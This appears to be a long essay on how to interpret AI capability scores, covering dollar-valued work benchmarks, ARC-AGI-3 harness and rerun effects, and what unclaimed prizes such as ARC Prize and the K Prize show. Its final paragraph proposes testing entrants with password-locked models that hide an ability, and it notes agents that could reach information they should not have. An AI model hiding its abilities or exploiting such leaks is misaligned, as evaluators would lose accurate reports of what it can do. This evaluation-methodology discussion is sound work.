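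The real benchmarks contain milder versions of this reversal. GPT-5 completed four projects in the Remote Labor Index and earned $1,180, while Grok 4 completed five and earned $858. In BountyBench, using the same harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro found one flaw worth $1,080, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found two worth a total of $1,025.

BountyBench's largest award, $30,485, could have produced a much more extreme result. No agent's total for finding or fixing flaws reached that amount, so none can have received credit for it. If the award counted for fixing, an agent that fixed only that flaw would have earned more than twice as much as the agent that earned $14,422 for fixing 36 flaws.

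Project values in the Remote Labor Index are also uneven. The median project cost $200, so a system that completed the cheaper half would earn at most $24,000 (120 × $200), or 17% of the total.

A simple count of completed jobs has the opposite fault, since it gives the same weight to a $50 bug fix and a $32,000 feature. An organiser should publish both the count and the dollar total. Publishing the number of jobs completed in each price range, and the total without the largest job, would also show whether one success produced most of the score.

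### What a price measures

Price is probably a poor guide to what is hard for AI, although a dollar score is often taken as a sign of how hard or valuable the work was. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' hours match their pay fairly well, so price probably doesn't predict a model's success well either.

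Prices also depend on who did the work and how badly the client needed it. If one designer charges $200 for a logo and another with better reviews charges $800, the second logo counts for four times as much, though both may be equally easy for a model to make. A client with a deadline tomorrow may pay extra, and a freelancer short of work may accept less. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which took 29 hours. Totals from benchmarks based on different professions are therefore hard to compare.

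The freelance market also changes. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a UCLA study by Siddiq and Zhang of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The posted hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for projects related to AI.

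Most of the Remote Labor Index projects with a known date came from the five years before its release, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust the prices for inflation. They say the prices therefore probably understate the work's current value. But the prices could overstate it if AI systems make a kind of job much cheaper, because their work would still be valued at what a person charged before AI could do it.

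The award for a security flaw is what a company chose to pay, which may be far less than the damage an attacker could do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their totals leave out the possible harm from attacks.

A finished job is also easier to specify than a new one. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers supplied the brief and files after completing the work, and the researchers checked that nothing important was missing and excluded projects that required contact with the client. Clients may leave out a measurement, change the colours after seeing a draft, or not know what they want. The AI system is credited with the freelancer's full fee, which included handling such problems, even though it works from a complete brief.

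### Costs that the credit leaves out

A client has to check the work before accepting it. Human evaluators in the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge each project. At launch, the best agent completed one project in 40, so a client would have spent about 7.6 hours checking work for each acceptable result. At $50 an hour, that is $380, more than the median project cost. At a success rate of 21.25%, checking takes about 54 minutes per acceptable result, or $45. Real clients might need longer because they have no finished version to compare with the AI's.

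Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5's completed projects were worth the average $600, it earned about $95 for each project it attempted (15.8% of $600). It would have lost money if it had spent more than that on average, and its spending cap was $150. Actual spending was probably below the cap, since the Center for AI Safety chose caps that most projects would not reach. The cost per completed project would show whether the work was worth buying.

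Mazeika and colleagues try to include costs with a measure they call autoflation, the fall in the price of all the projects together if the client uses AI whenever it does a job more cheaply:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful price for each project) ÷ (sum of the human prices)

In a made-up example, an AI system completes a $200 project for $20, then spends $50 attempting a $1,000 project but fails, so a person has to do it instead. The formula gives a saving of 1 − (20 + 1,000) ÷ (200 + 1,000), or 15%. The client actually saves about 11%, because the formula ignores the $50 spent on the failed attempt. Scale Labs also defines a "cost savings" score that averages the percentage saved on each project. The same two projects would score 45%, the average of 90% and zero. Organisers who publish a saving should say which formula they used.

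In BountyBench, Codex with o3 earned $3,720 for finding flaws and used $123 worth of tokens, apparently for all 40 tasks. The $123 doesn't include the work of installing the software and preparing its servers and databases, which the researchers had already done. They say adding a system or task could take tens of hours, and someone looking for flaws in new software would have to do much of that work or pay for it.

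### Money that somebody actually pays

All these scores rest on the assumption that the AI system gets the job. A freelancer has to compete with other bidders for it, and one whose clients rejected four projects out of five would soon have bad reviews. A bug bounty programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so if several agents find the same flaw, they can't all collect the award.

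ClawWork, a test described by Reliable Data Engineering (2026), makes agents pay their own costs. An agent starts with $10, earns a fee for each professional task, and pays for tools such as web search. It drops out if its balance reaches zero, and its score is the money it has left. The money is simulated, though, and because the starting balance is small, an able agent could go broke through bad luck before earning anything. If each attempt cost $2 and succeeded 30% of the time, for example, an agent would fail its first five attempts and go broke about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

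Hacking contests have paid real prizes, but the $750 that CAI won was a small fraction of what its harness would have cost to build. Tenzai's win on HackerOne is closer to paid work because the targets were real organisations' networks. Judging whether Tenzai made a profit would require knowing how much it received in prizes and bounties, how much it spent on models and how many hours its staff worked on it.

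An organiser who wants to measure real earnings could give an agent a budget, let it look for work, and keep full accounts:

profit = payments received − refunds − platform fees − inference and tools − cost of human help

The accounts should include every job the agent applied for. Suppose it applies for 100 jobs at $200 each, wins ten, and satisfies four clients, who pay a total of $800. If each of the ten attempts costs $50 to run and needs an hour of supervision at $30, the agent breaks even before paying the platform's fees. It would score $800 on a benchmark made from the same ten jobs.

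## Judging a winning score

A high score, in dollars or percentages, shows that a particular model can do the tasks in the test with a particular harness and budget. This assumes that the evaluator is sound, the entrant followed the rules, and luck is an unlikely explanation.

A valid score is a lower bound on the best a model can do, meaning the highest score it could be expected to get on a set of tasks with any harness and budget. Nobody can try every combination, but each valid result shows that the maximum is at least about that high. A better harness may later raise the bound, and another team's failure doesn't lower it.

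The bound applies to the model only if the model produced the solutions. If the people who built the harness wrote the solution to each puzzle into it, their score shows what the whole system can do but is almost no evidence of what the model can do.

Lower bounds also can't rank models. If one team gets 38% from model A and another gets 30% from model B with a different harness, model B may still be better, because the second team's harness may be worse. A lower bound is also a poor guide to ordinary use, since most people lack the winning team's harness and budget and want help with other tasks.

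Between July and September 2026, reported scores on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of games without instructions, rose from under 8% to almost 100%. Several comparisons people made between those scores were wrong.

The scores all came from commercial models, which can't run in the prize contest because it is offline, so none came from a paid prize entry. According to ARC Prize, the contest's first milestone winner, The Duck, uses a small open model that turns the state of a game into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. The prize benchmark drew attention from AI companies and researchers, but the prize money didn't pay for their work.

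### The games and their score

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* explains. On each turn, the player sees one or more coloured grids of 64 by 64 squares and a list of available actions, such as moving, clicking on a square or undoing a move. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to complete a level. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a public game called FT09, in which the player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

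As in the prize contest, an agent's score on a level is (reference player's actions ÷ agent's actions)², capped at 1. According to The Decoder, later levels carry more weight, and only actions that change the game are counted. An agent therefore loses no points for thinking longer.

The squaring makes these percentages hard to interpret. An agent that finishes every level with r times as many actions as the reference player scores 1/r², so twice as many actions gives 25%. A score of 38% could come from an agent that finished every level with about 62% more actions than the reference player, or from one that earned full scores on levels carrying 38% of the total weight and failed the rest. Only the number of completed levels distinguishes the two.

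ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat each game, but only 6 of the 12 people who tried tr87, one of the public games, beat it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A model could therefore score well below 100% and still play better than most beginners.

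### GPT-5.6 Sol and the two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had three scores.

| Set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| Public | Official | 13.3% |
| Public | OpenAI's, with two settings changed | 38.3% |

OpenAI blamed the official harness for much of Sol's poor play. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

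OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and, when the history grew too long, summarised the old material instead of deleting it, a method OpenAI calls compaction. With these two settings, Sol spent less time thinking before each move and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so readers can't tell which mattered more.

The improvement was 25 percentage points, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Measuring it from 7.8% would also count the difference between the two sets of games.

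The Decoder made a related mistake when it wrote that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. Sol's score was on the public games, while Opus 5's was on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. If that ratio also held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. An estimate based on one ratio is weak, but it shows that the choice of games could reverse the ranking.

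The harnesses differed too. Opus 5 ran in ARC Prize's official harness, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests it would probably have scored higher in Claude Code. The two scores don't show which model was better at the games.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that ARC Prize designed the public games as an easier demonstration set and reserves the hidden games for claims about how well a system generalises. Developers can also study the public games and adjust their harnesses until they win. Stanford AIMS Lab says ARC Prize therefore does not accept public scores as a valid measure of progress.

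### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Several teams had already got models to score far higher on the public games than the official harness did. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the 25 games and scored 58.12%. The agent wrote a Python program to simulate each game, checked it against all its observations so far, simplified it, and used it to plan moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for the same model on the semi-private set. Again the sets differ, but an easier set is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

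The team that scored 58.12% also checked whether its agent could find information it wasn't supposed to have, since the agent had broad access to the computer it ran on. They found leaks in earlier versions of the harness and closed them. Any team that runs a coding agent on a benchmark should check for leaks too.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported that their harness, Schema, scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize had not verified these scores.

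Part of Schema's score comes from rerunning low-scoring games. Zeng and colleagues first ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, and kept the higher score. For the other result, they used Sol at a high reasoning level and then at its maximum.

This rule would raise the average even if the second model were no better than the first. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game 70% of the time and zero otherwise. With one run per game, it averages 70. If the team reruns each failure once and keeps the better score, the average rises to 91 (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The agent hasn't improved, but its unlucky failures get a second try.

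The rule also leaves out actions taken in the worse run. If the reference player needs 20 actions for a level, and an agent takes 30 in a failed run before finishing in 20 on the next, the better run scores 100%. Counting all 50 actions would give (20 ÷ 50)², or 16%. The team also needs the score to decide which games to rerun. Someone with a new game could see whether the agent had finished it, but not whether its efficiency score was below 80, because that depends on how many actions other people took.

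Zeng and colleagues used a fixed rule and disclosed it, so readers know to discount the result. The score reflects the combined work of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with reruns, so it can't be credited to either model alone. Publishing the first-run scores next to the final ones would show how much the reruns added.

NVIDIA then announced a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 in a system called AVO, which it originally built to optimise software on its chips. AVO keeps a memory of its earlier work, and a supervisor program redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA says these are not results on the semi-private or private sets.

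NVIDIA used ARC Prize's official scorecard, so an arithmetic mistake is unlikely. But a scorecard can't show how much practice came before the run, and NVIDIA doesn't report the number of earlier attempts or the cost. ARC Prize lists results like this on a separate community leaderboard. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that ARC Prize can't verify self-reported scores and will check them independently only in exceptional cases.

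NVIDIA's announcement opens by saying that AVO took Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Further down, it rightly warns that these numbers don't measure AVO's contribution, because the evaluation set-up and reasoning level also differed. A better comparison is with *VISTA* (2026), the harness whose interface NVIDIA based its own on. With Opus 5, VISTA completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions. AVO used about 12% fewer, which is a respectable improvement but much smaller than the 70-point gain.

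Scores on the public games can no longer distinguish between the best harnesses. Strands Agents reported 99.95% for its toolkit for building agents. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reported 100% with GPT-5.6, with an official scorecard. He also got 96.42% from Gemini 3.7 Flash by giving it manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that one model can teach another, but the score isn't directly comparable with the human baseline, which was set by people playing for the first time without a manual.

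### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. It used two harnesses, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, the two features OpenAI had argued for in July. ARC Prize gives scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort.

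| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

This is much better evidence about a harness than NVIDIA's comparison, because the model, the hidden games and the organiser stayed the same. It shows that Astra can score at least 99.9% on these games. The 62.7% correctly measures Astra in the Standard harness, but it is far below the model's limit.

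The higher-scoring run also cost less. If each run covered all 55 games, the run that scored 62.7% cost about $475 per game and the one that scored 99.9% cost about $342. More reasoning also lowered the cost, because Astra finished in fewer actions and so made fewer calls to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none. Presumably there was little or no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so some of the gain must have come from another difference, such as how the harness handled the conversation history.

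Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI also changed its reported ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). The draft figure matches ARC Prize's score at maximum effort, and OpenAI notes in the post that it reports the best score at any effort level. It may simply have switched from the maximum-effort score to the best one. Choosing the best of several runs adds a bias like the one in Schema's score, but the bias is small here because the four scores in the table differ by at most 1.5 points.

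After the post was published, OpenAI changed several other figures, some of them more than once. For example, it raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Forlini quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI, who would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a result. A dated list of corrections under the table would be enough to do this.

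OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score supports that claim for these games, but it doesn't establish that Astra can do everything a person can, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence). The gap between models on the games is also a poor guide to the gap on other tasks. Astra scored more than twice as high as Opus 5 in the Standard harness, yet TNW reports that the two tied at 67 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

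### Dividing the credit between model and harness

ARC Prize used a plain harness to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. OpenAI objects that a plain harness isn't neutral. The company trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions customers seldom encounter. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use the same settings as its products.

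François Chollet accepted much of this in his reply. As in the dispute over game-specific logic, he distinguished general settings open to every customer from harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder reports that he also acknowledged that companies using different settings might not be compared on equal terms, which he was willing to accept.

Retained reasoning and compaction are clearly on the permitted side of this line. VISTA is harder to classify. It uses the same short prompt for every ARC-AGI-3 game, and its developers used the same template on two other game benchmarks. The prompt contains no game rules, but it tells the model to finish in as few actions as possible, predict the result of each move, and keep a written guide to the game. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, the model had no information about how it would be scored. VISTA gives the model the objective and some good advice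 on method, which is human knowledge even though it isn't specific to any game.

What counts as outside help will probably change over time, too. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into the models, as happened with asking a model to reason step by step.

Even with an agreed line, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. These are the scores for Sol and Astra on the semi-private games, using a rough estimate of 22% for the unpublished result.

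| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 22% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total rise is 92 points. If the model changes first, it contributes 55 points and the harness adds 37. If the harness changes first, it contributes about 15 and the model adds 77. The harness raises Astra's score more than Sol's, so its share of the rise depends on the order. Averaging the two orders gives about 66 points to the model and 26 to the harness, but that is only a convention. Publishing all four scores is more informative, but it requires running the old model in the new harness, which is the run people most often leave out.

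### Games that nobody could prepare for

A harness without any explicit game rules can still suit the games its builders practised on. In the Duke University test, the hand-crafted harness did well on a familiar game but scored zero on an unfamiliar one.

A model can also become too specialised in a benchmark's format. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize credited to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without using the hidden games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. It statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

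Results on individual games are more informative than the average score. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same kind of game.

This is suggestive, but far from proof. Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on, one game is a small sample, and a better model may not gain equally on two benchmarks with different scoring. Still, if better general reasoning explained the whole gain, one would expect more of it to carry over. The 30.2% is a sound lower bound on what Opus 5 can do on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, but a doubtful measure of how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of game.

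Astra's 99.9% is better protected against tuning than the public scores, because the developers of its harness couldn't study the semi-private games. But those games are similar in kind to the public ones, and each test of a commercial model risks leaking them. ARC Prize's fully private games would be a cleaner test, but running Astra on them would create the same risk. The remaining option is to write new games, preferably with mechanics the old ones don't use.

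### A checklist for a winning score

1. Identify the set of tasks, and compare scores only within the same set. If the tasks were public, find out whether the team developed its harness on them.
2. Get the exact model version, reasoning level and harness settings. Check whether an ordinary customer can buy that combination, and look for a score from the same model in a simpler harness.
3. List the knowledge that people supplied, including instructions about the scoring and notes from earlier runs. If possible, ask somebody who knows the tasks to read the prompts, since a hint may look harmless to anyone else.
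4. Ask how many times the team attempted each task, including practice runs, and how it chose which result to report. Recalculate the score from the first attempts if the team has published them.
5. Find the total cost, including discarded runs, along with the number of tokens. If two harnesses had different budgets, look for a run of the cheaper one with the larger budget.
6. Retest the winner on new tasks, without changing the model, prompts or code. If an agent completes all of 20 new games, its true completion rate on games like them is probably at least 86% (0.95 confidence, from 0.05^(1/20)). With ten games, the figure falls to 74%.

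## Judging an unclaimed prize or a low score

Winning a capability prize takes an AI system that can do the task, an entrant who knows how to elicit that ability, and rules that allow enough computing for it to work. An unclaimed prize shows that at least one of these was missing, but seldom which one, so it doesn't on its own establish that AI can't do the task.

### How far to change one's mind

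Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI system has the ability a prize is meant to test. There is a 50% chance that someone who can elicit it enters, and a 40% chance that the rules allow enough computing. If the two are independent, the chance of a winner is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the prize has an 80% chance of going unclaimed even though the system has the ability.

If the ability doesn't exist and the evaluator is sound, the prize goes unclaimed every time. The two situations therefore look much alike from outside. Someone who gave the ability a probability of a before the contest should afterwards give it

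a × (1 − e × c) ÷ (a × (1 − e × c) + 1 − a)

where e is the chance that a capable entrant takes part and c is the chance that the rules allow enough computing. The table starts from a = 0.5.

| Capable entrant (e) | Enough computing (c) | No winner, though the ability exists | Belief in the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 64% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 35% |
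| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 16% |

In the first row, months without a claim should lower a reader's estimate only from 50% to 44%. Raising one chance doesn't help much if the other stays low.

Nobody knows e and c for a real contest, and the two are usually linked. For example, a contest that bans commercial models also loses many of the people who know those models best. But a reader can often tell whether either chance was low, and the ARC Prize contests now offer some evidence about both.

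### Three years of ARC Prize

The first contest, in 2024, used ARC-AGI-1 and had a pass mark of 85%. ARC Prize (2024) received 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, and nobody won the grand prize.

That failure looked unusually informative because ARC Prize also ran a public leaderboard that allowed large commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computing, and to its surprise, the scores there were close to those in the contest. A careful reader could have concluded that the computing limit wasn't the main obstacle. Before the end of that December, the larger run of OpenAI's o3 preview had passed 85%. The leaderboard had fairly reflected the models people could use at the time, but it was out of date within weeks.

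In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the best of its 1,455 teams scored 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the next two scored 16.53% and 12.64%. NVIDIA describes the winners as two of its own researchers, both Kaggle Grandmasters. They used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned for the task.

At about the same time, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% outside the contest, at a much higher cost. By July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge reports, GPT-5.6 had passed 90%, above the 85% the prize required. It couldn't have won, because it runs only on OpenAI's servers.

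In November 2025, probably no AI system could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, since the best verified scores from commercial models were also far lower. But the unclaimed prize was a poor reason to believe this, because the contest had tested small open models on about $50 of computing, and its best score was less than half of what people could already get by paying more.

ARC Prize's founders interpreted their own result more carefully, writing in January 2026 that engineering was the main obstacle to an accurate solution, while an efficient one still needed new scientific ideas. Their claim about accuracy held up well, as commercial models passed the mark within six months. The claim about efficiency looks less certain if GPT-5.6's cost was as negligible as the newsletter reports.

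ARC Prize is due to announce the 2026 results on 4 December. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports a score of 56.67%, the highest in any entrant's paper by November. That score is on the 120 semi-private tasks, not the private ones that decide the prizes, and another team may have done better. It is more than twice the 2025 winning score, though the two come from different sets of tasks, and 28 points below the score required for the $150,000 bonus.

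A very different entry, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. It combined the 2025 winner's model with a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. The program alone scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. The winner's model alone averaged 28.96% when Nguyen and Trinh ran the released version, and identical runs varied with a standard deviation of about two points, so the search program may have added little. Still, the tight budget attracted a cheap method that might never have been entered in an uncapped contest.

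### One model inside and outside the rules

Nguyen and Trinh's paper is the best available evidence on how much contest rules and limits in an entrant's skill can lower a score. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, under the contest's limits of twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. ARC Prize had tested the same model without the twelve-hour limit, at $0.45 per task. All scores in the table are for the semi-private tasks.

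| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| No twelve-hour limit, tested by ARC Prize | 42.4% |
| Contest limits, two attempts of up to 64K tokens | 26.8% |
| Contest limits, two attempts of up to 88K tokens | 18.9% |
| Contest limits, fine-tuned model and redesigned harness | 44.0% |

The model scored worse when it was allowed more tokens for reasoning. The contest hardware could generate about 21 million tokens in twelve hours. Each run covers 240 tasks with roughly 340 test grids, which leaves about 62,000 tokens per grid. When the model was allowed two attempts of up to 88,000 tokens each, time ran out before it had answered many of the grids. The same model scored 53.3% on the public tasks with no time limit, using one attempt of 88,000 tokens and one of 64,000.

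So a reader who saw only the 18.9% would think the model couldn't do four-fifths of the tasks, when many of them had never been answered.

The redesigned harness started a first attempt of up to 56,000 tokens on every grid before it began any second attempts. It also cut off overlong reasoning inside the serving software, so the model could answer without processing everything again. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program for the rule, and the harness checked the program against the worked examples. Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain to these changes, not to the fine-tuning. The contest rules had stayed the same, so a less skilled team could easily have stopped at 27% and blamed the model or the computing limit.

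The fine-tuning could also lower the score. A version trained on a larger set of examples, including reasoning from other models, scored 29.0% with the same code.

Nguyen and Trinh's 56.67% came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which contains many small sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. The full model left so little memory that it could work on only a few puzzles at a time, so they removed up to 216 of the 512 experts in each layer to free memory. A team that couldn't do this might have dismissed the model as too big for the contest.

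The entrants made 189 runs on the same 120 tasks, so choosing the best one probably inflated the 56.67% score a little. But few entrants publish so many of their failures, and without them nobody could tell whether a low score came from a slow harness or a weak model.

The ARC-AGI-3 track shows how quickly a low contest score can become outdated. The winner of the June milestone scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports an official score of 16.53 a few months later, on the same kind of hardware. Banwait's first version, adapted from an open harness called Prime Agent, had scored no more than 0.27. The makers of Prime Agent report 95.5 on the public games with Claude Opus 5. The games and models differ, so the harness alone doesn't account for the gap, but the score near zero was a poor measure of the harness.

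Banwait thinks that models fail these games mostly because they can't see the board properly. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one public game in four ways:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The board as a grid of numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| A picture of the board | 12 to 24 |
| A picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

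A person needs about ten. These were single trials on one easy level, so they can't establish how often a picture helps, but they show that changing the input format can turn a complete failure into a better-than-human result. The rise from 1.21 to 16.53 is harder to explain, because Banwait also used a newer model than the June winner.

### The K Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, set up the K Prize to test AI on programming problems it could not have seen in training. Entrants had to submit their systems by 12 March 2025. The organisers then built the test from problems people reported after that date on GitHub, where programmers share code.

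TechCrunch reported in July 2025 that the first winner, Brazilian prompt engineer Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, had received $50,000 for solving 7.5% of the problems. Konwinski has promised $1 million to the first open-source model that scores above 90%, and he planned to repeat the contest every few months.

The best systems were then scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, which also uses problems from GitHub. Models may have memorised the older test, but the gap between the two scores does not prove it, because the K Prize ran offline with limited computing power. Konwinski told TechCrunch that the scores would have been different if the large companies had entered their biggest models. He had designed the contest to favour smaller, open models because he wanted to make the competition more even.

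That is a good reason for a contest meant to encourage open research. For measuring AI, though, it leaves at least three possible explanations for the 7.5% score: contamination of SWE-bench, harder problems in the K Prize, and weaker models. Konwinski wasn't sure whether contamination or the new problems explained the gap between the two benchmarks' scores.

The organisers could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. They could run a leading commercial model on the K Prize problems after the deadline to see how much the choice of model mattered, and run the winning entry on SWE-bench Verified to see whether it also did badly on the old problems. If the commercial model scored 70% on the fresh problems, contamination could explain little of the gap. If it scored 15%, the reader would still need to find out whether the new problems were harder.

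### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A contest can also pay people to find tasks that models do badly. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran from June to October 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task told the model to write a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and gave it the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish with the familiar "fonder".

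The organisers received more than 80 distinct submissions over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the second prizes.

Here, by contrast, an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that no serious and consistent failure of this sort existed, because entrants had only four months to look for one and needed to know which situations to test.

The tasks that did win were a poor guide to how larger models would perform. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested all eleven on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computing as those in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again in the largest model, and on the remaining one it improved with size. Showing the model one worked example, or asking it to reason step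 by step, helped further.

Wei and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model, such as completing a well-known saying. A medium-sized model is capable enough to do the easier task instead, while a larger one can recognise the distraction and follow the instruction. The contest's measurements were sound for the models and prompts it used. It would have been a mistake to assume that the trend would continue in larger models, or that a model that failed without worked examples would fail with any prompt.

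### Why capable teams stay out

The people best able to win a prize may not want to compete for it, as with the start-ups that ignored Palisade's invitations. One reason is the entry rules. Under ARC Prize's offline and open-source rules, OpenAI could enter GPT-5.6 only by handing over the model and releasing it openly, which no sensible company would do for a $150,000 bonus.

The prize may also be trivial to a large company. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue, less than the biggest AI companies now have, takes in $700,000 about every 37 minutes. Employing a few engineers for a year would cost it more than that, and they could be improving a product instead.

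A company also risks its reputation by entering. People may dismiss a win as expected, but the press would be likely to report a twentieth-place finish behind a team of students. This is a guess, since companies rarely explain why they didn't enter a contest. If it is right, organisers could attract more companies by letting teams compete under an alias and reveal their names afterwards. Palisade's contest identified one entrant only as a leading AI lab.

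Small teams have different reasons. They may not be able to pay for enough failed runs, or they may assume that a famous competitor has already won.

These obstacles didn't deter the NVIDIA team, but other teams can work on a problem without entering the contest. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI in 2024, and it had heard from several large companies with internal projects. An organiser can't tell from the list of entries whether such a team solved the task privately, tried and failed, or soon lost interest. Asking them would be worthwhile, even if only some reply.

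### When a failure is informative

An unclaimed prize or low score is stronger evidence that AI systems can't do a task when capable people clearly tried. The number of registered teams is a poor measure of that. Teams that have won similar contests, used current models and spent weeks on the task are a better sign. If no such teams enter, the organiser can pay two or three to try, and publish how many hours each one worked.

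An organiser could estimate how often entrants would miss an ability that exists by giving them a model with a password-locked ability, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, without telling them what the model can do, and counting how many find the ability. If only four teams out of ten do, the same teams' failure on the real task is weak evidence that the model can't do it. A deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but this test is still better than guessing e.

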